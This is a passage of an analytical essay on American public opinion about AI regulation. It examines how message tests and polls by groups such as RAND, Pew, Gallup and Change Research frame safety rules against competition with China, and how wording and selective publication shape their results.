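ITIF also objects to the questions in the accompanying polls. One question asked respondents to choose between helping displaced workers, at some cost to technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives that would let them profit "while eliminating jobs". Fifty-eight per cent chose the workers and 20 per cent the companies. ITIF is right that the wording makes the second option hard to choose. Its complaint that Blue Rose Research buried the balanced findings is weaker, because the figures ITIF prefers,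 with 44 per cent optimistic about AI and 41 per cent pessimistic, are on the same slide as the alarming ones. A second question on that slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, found 18 per cent optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic.

Companies that sell AI surely test their messages as well, but no group backed by the industry seems to have published a test of messages against regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues mention political committees set up to elect legislators who would not regulate AI, and such committees normally test their advertisements. The nearest published evidence comes from Engagious, which also tested a "techno-optimistic" script. Its participants did not believe the promises about health, food and the economy, and they rejected the description of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the firm was looking for the best case for safety rules, and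 an industry group would probably have written a better script for its own side.

Advertising agencies have disclosed some of the industry's private research. Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* reports that Mother, the agency behind Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, tracks online feelings about AI with an internal dashboard and usually finds them neutral to negative. Its head of strategy in Los Angeles says that some campaigns aim only for "a couple notches above apathy". A strategist at another agency, VML, recommends leaving the term "AI" out of advertisements. These agencies are selling products, and the public does not know whether their approach would also weaken support for regulation, though their clients may.

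### Who paid and what stayed private

Engagious names no client for the dial tests, but I doubt it ran them for its own interest, because the script is an argument for particular laws and the summary reads like advice to a campaign. Readers therefore cannot tell who chose the six policies or whether the firm tested other scripts that did worse. Toscano and Stone do not say who funded their survey either, although the institute publicly opposes preemption. Trippenbach and colleagues are more open about their aims. They reported that extinction messages did badly, even though they say such warnings had moved them to act. But they had already argued for messages about everyday harms, and the test supported that position.

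Selective publication can mislead even when every published number is correct. If a group tests 20 messages that have no effect, using the usual threshold for significance, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will appear to work. If the group publishes only that one, readers will wrongly think it is persuasive. Picking the best result from a large set of messages that do work also exaggerates that message's effect. If 1,000 videos all had the same true effect and the standard error of each test was 2 points, the best would look more than 6 points better than it really was. Blue Rose Research's comparison of topics is less affected because it averages over many videos, but the measured success of the single script the group chose to print may be partly due to luck.

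Campaigns also have a reason to hide their best results, since opponents could prepare an answer. The published tests are therefore probably missing both the failures and some of the most effective messages, and outsiders can't tell which gap is larger. The direction of the bias is especially hard to guess for extinction warnings, because groups that want to stop superintelligence would be tempted to withhold tests in which the warning failed, while groups that prefer to talk about jobs would be tempted to withhold tests in which it worked. A campaign could fix much of this by registering its messages and questions before fieldwork, as Hoes and Gilardi did, and releasing all the results after the campaign ends.

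## Polls that set AI safety against beating China

Most Americans tell pollsters that the United States should lead the world in AI, but when pollsters ask them to choose between keeping that lead and having strict safety rules, more of them choose the rules than the lead. Both findings can hold because people can want a lead and strict rules at the same time, and because their answers depend on how pollsters and their sponsors word the questions. Politicians and campaigners tend to quote only the finding that suits them.

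### How much Americans want to lead

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 for *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND says it initiated the survey itself and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. Participants rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or higher. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose 6 or higher.

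RAND also looked at whether rivalry with China drives these answers. People who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. Familiarity had no clear link to how much people worried about China. RAND concluded that many Americans want the lead because they see AI as an opportunity, while their worry about a Chinese lead comes from their general view of China.

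That is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. People who follow AI closely have probably also heard more politicians say that the country must win. RAND does not report a comparison between people's worry about a Chinese lead and their general opinion of China, which would have tested the second half of its conclusion more directly.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm. Pew, which takes no position on policy, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent said somewhat important, and 22 per cent said not too or not at all important. Advocates of racing could truthfully cite the 77 per cent who think leadership is at least somewhat important, while opponents could point out that fewer than half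 think it is extremely or very important.

RAND's 72 per cent includes people who chose 6, just above the midpoint, and many of them would probably have picked "somewhat" if Pew had asked them. The gap between that figure and Pew's 43 per cent is therefore not evidence that enthusiasm fell between 2025 and 2026.

The parties disagree more about leadership than about most safety rules. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called leadership extremely or very important. The age gap was larger, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over giving those answers, compared with 26 per cent of people under 30.

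### Asking people to choose

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey that asked adults to choose between safety rules and faster AI development, a trade-off that questions about leadership alone leave out. Eighty per cent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI "more slowly". Nine per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, and 11 per cent were unsure. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

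These two figures explain much of the puzzle. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 per cent must have given both answers, because 80 and 79 per cent add up to 59 points more than 100. Similarly, Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that many people supported both military investment in AI and cooperation with China.

Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. The support for safety rules is more credible because it does not obviously help the think tank's case. But respondents agreed to "maintain" unspecified rules, which is easier than agreeing to new ones.

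Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, has asked voters about the trade-off more than once. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 62 per cent wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Twenty per cent preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this made AI riskier. In the same survey, 65 per cent thought it was worth trying to preserve the American lead over China, including 80 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats.

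In April 2026 Change Research included the argument about China in a trade-off question it put to 2,702 registered voters. A majority still preferred stricter rules, even if these might give China the lead. According to the firm, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents were, but more Republicans favoured it than opposed it. The firm's article doesn't give the size of the majority and directs readers to its data portal for the full figures.

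An earlier survey by the firm, of 1,741 voters in February 2026, suggests why voters may be willing to risk the lead. Seventy per cent expected AI to change their lives somewhat or a lot within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better. People who expect AI to make their lives worse have less to gain from their country building it first.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a different kind of poll, commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. More people supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than agreed that it was important for America to lead China in technology. Respondents could agree with every statement, so despite the headline, the poll doesn't show which goal people would give up if they could not have both.

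### What "falling behind" is said to cost

Polls describe the downside of prioritising safety in terms ranging from "more slowly" to a Chinese victory. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked the most pointed version in March 2026, when it surveyed 1,000 registered voters on which was the bigger risk: leaving AI companies with limited regulation, or bringing in strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Forty-three per cent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 per cent said strict regulation and 23 per cent were unsure. Napolitan paid for the survey as a service to its members.

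The question describes the worst consequence of strict rules but no consequence of weak ones, such as an attack on a power grid. Strict rules still had more support, though by a much smaller margin than in the polls that did not mention China. Napolitan News Service reported that 48 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats called limited regulation the bigger risk, but a difference of that size between the parties could easily arise by chance in a sample of 1,000.

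A Fox News poll didn't mention China or offer an "unsure" option. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80 per cent of 1,002 registered voters wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, while 19 per cent wanted the reverse. Fox News hired one Democratic and one Republican firm to run the poll, which guards against a partisan slant, but the choice was still an easy one because hardly anyone is against protecting the public.

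| Poll | Stated cost of rules or caution | Is China named? | For rules or caution | For speed or fewer rules | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | AI develops more slowly | No | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Innovation slows | No | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | Innovation has lower priority | No | 80% | 19% | 1% |
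| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become the world leader | Yes | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | China might take the lead | Yes | Majority | No figure | No figure |

The polls in the table also differ in who answered, when, and whether the question was about "rules", "strict rules" or a "risk", so the table can't show that naming China cuts support for rules almost in half. Change Research named China and still found a majority. Measuring the effect of naming China would require a comparison in which nothing else changes.

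Asking about losing the lead also presupposes that the United States has it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, only 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, 18 per cent thought the two were equal and 33 per cent were unsure. Someone who believes China is already ahead gives up little by accepting rules that might lose America the lead, so she may choose the rules without weighing the trade-off the pollster had in mind.

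### Polls that changed the wording

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group associated with former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, came closest to isolating the effect of the argument about China. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader and asked again.

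| Preferred policy | Before the China threat | After the China threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid development | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| Allow development as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 points |

So the argument about China seems to persuade some people, but not enough to reverse the result. The project drew the same conclusion, though its summary opens with the 43 per cent who thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The project referred to "the Chinese Communist Party", which probably sounds more threatening to Americans than "China" does.

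As in any before-and-after study, some people may have changed their answers because being asked twice suggested that they should, while others may have stuck to their first answers to seem consistent. People also heard about the Chinese threat without hearing a counterargument. Even so, the shift was bigger than the one Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist passage produced, perhaps because everyone in their experiment had already read about an arms race.

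Randomized tests of question wording have mostly found small effects, though none seems to have examined the effect of mentioning China in a question about regulation. In April 2023, YouGov found that support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development was 58 per cent when the question gave no argument, 61 per cent when it gave an argument in favour and 60 per cent when it gave arguments on both sides. Zhang and Dafoe varied whether a question about the need for careful management referred to AI, robots or both, and GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that this did not change the answers.

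Changing the alternative offered in a poll can affect the result far more than changing a word. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21 per cent did when the other choice was mandatory safety standards. Both figures are accurate, so a campaigner could cite the first to claim that most voters want a ban or the second to claim that few do.

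The institute, which campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, has long included a moderate option in its polls. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". According to TIME, 75 per cent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats chose the careful approach. That approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters worried about China also had a reason to choose it.

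When the institute named China, the majority shrank. Fifty per cent wanted the US to use its advantage to stop anyone from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Twenty-three per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The cautious option still assumed an American advantage and did not involve giving it up. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that people overwhelmingly wanted "mitigated AI development with guardrails" when the poll included that option. In 2026 the institute listed losing ground to China among the arguments against regulation, but the forced choices described in its report don't require voters to accept that loss.

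Advocates can also mislead by choosing which results to repeat. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, includes Gallup's finding that 80 per cent would keep safety rules, but its entry for that poll omits the 79 per cent who want the United States to have the most advanced AI. RAND's article, published three months after the White House plan that called for American dominance, concludes that the public and policy are "in sync" but does not address what people would give up to win.

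### Cooperating with a rival

The wording also affects how far apart the parties appear on international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred independence. Gallup asked how the country should develop AI technology, and the options included working with a broad coalition of allies, working with only the closest allies, and working independently. Only 19 per cent of Republicans chose to work independently. Both results may be right, because "other countries" could include China and writing rules together is different from doing research together.

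Most Republicans supported negotiating an AI agreement with China when a poll named Trump as the negotiator. *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. Seventy-seven per cent said they would support Trump negotiating such an agreement, and 9 per cent said they would oppose it. But in the survey by America's New Majority Project, 82 per cent of Republicans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Conservative men in Engagious's dial tests also worried that China would not restrain itself.

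A voter can favour negotiating with a government she distrusts, especially if the agreement includes inspections. But naming Trump also gave Republicans a party cue. To measure its effect, ARI would have needed to ask a second group a version of the question that said "the president" or named no one. Trump has since refused to slow AI development, and the May poll can't show how many Republicans would follow him.

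Rivalry with China is not always an argument against regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls on AI, the widest party gap in the survey. In 2024, 73 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats told the institute that exporting powerful models to potential adversaries should be illegal.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

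Most of these polls ask people to choose between two fixed sentences, so a vague or attractive phrase can decide the result. The Swedish political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg reduced this problem by using a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and used a commercial panel company to recruit at least 2,000 people per country.

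Each participant compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short passage of similar length on the benefits and the risks. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- whether they would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI";
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules;
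- whether the rules would be national or international.

Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

Overall, participants chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 per cent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so each of those pairs added one win and one loss for that aim. When the aims differed, participants chose the safety proposal roughly 60 per cent of the time.

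That is a clear preference, but much weaker than Gallup's 80 to 9. Several features of the design would weaken it. Both proposals were regulations, so people who wanted rules could get them without choosing safety. Participants also weighed who would write the rules, and could not say that they were unsure. Some clicked without much thought. Only 61 per cent passed a demanding attention check, and participants chose the first proposal 56 per cent of the time whatever it contained. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among people who passed the check.

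The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China the estimate also favoured safety, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about technology-driven growth. Chinese participants were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation, which would fit this explanation if they want rules that help the industry develop.

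The Indian result is less reliable than the Chinese one. Too few people with little education answered the survey in India, so the researchers gave some of those who did up to 17 times the average weight, which makes the estimate noisy. Only 47 per cent of Indian participants passed the attention check, and participants who click at random pull the result towards an even split. Inattention does not explain the Chinese result well, because 69 per cent passed there. Without weighting, the preference for safety was statistically significant in both countries.

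The Chinese estimate points towards safety, so it does not confirm, as some Americans might think, that China will never slow down. Participants were also not told that choosing safety would mean their country losing its position. The two leading AI powers differed from most of the other countries on international rules. Chinese participants preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation.

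People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. If legislators mostly talk to such people, they may overestimate how much the public cares about innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is more tentative than their main results.

### Months of race talk

A well-designed poll can show how many people choose safety over speed under a particular wording, but not how they would have answered without years of hearing that America must beat China. Almost everyone has heard the race framing, and those who have heard it most often probably differ from the rest in age, politics and interest in technology.

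Change Research found majority support for stricter AI rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, even though the White House released a plan between the two polls that called for winning the AI race. This suggests that the rhetoric did not turn voters against regulation. It may still have reduced support for stricter rules, since bad news about AI over the same months could have offset the reduction.

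The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania tracks opinion better because it questions many of the same people again. In its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65 per cent of respondents said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center's August 2026 topline report put the figure at 68 per cent in June and July, a rise small enough to be chance. Opposition to building data centres nearby rose by 12 points over the same four months, so opinions about AI can evidently move quickly.

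The center offered a middle answer, "about the right amount", which 22 per cent chose, and did not mention any downside to the government doing more. Eighty per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said "too little", a much wider gap than the AI Policy Institute found on mandatory standards, which 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans favoured. One likely reason is that the center asked people to judge what the government had done, and Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise the Trump administration.

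Changing a label can also change what a result seems to mean. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how AI would affect "Relations between the United States and China", and only 5 per cent expected a positive effect (*AI Topline*, 2026). The August report prints that result under the heading "U.S. competition with China". Someone who read only the August report might think that hardly any Americans expect AI to help their country compete, although the original label was about how well the two countries get along.

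Even a panel can't isolate the effect of race rhetoric unless researchers control who hears it. They could pay panel members to read a weekly news digest for six months. A random half would get articles that present AI as a race with China, and the other half would get articles on the same events that don't mention a rival. At the end, everyone would answer two versions of the trade-off question, one that names China and one that doesn't.
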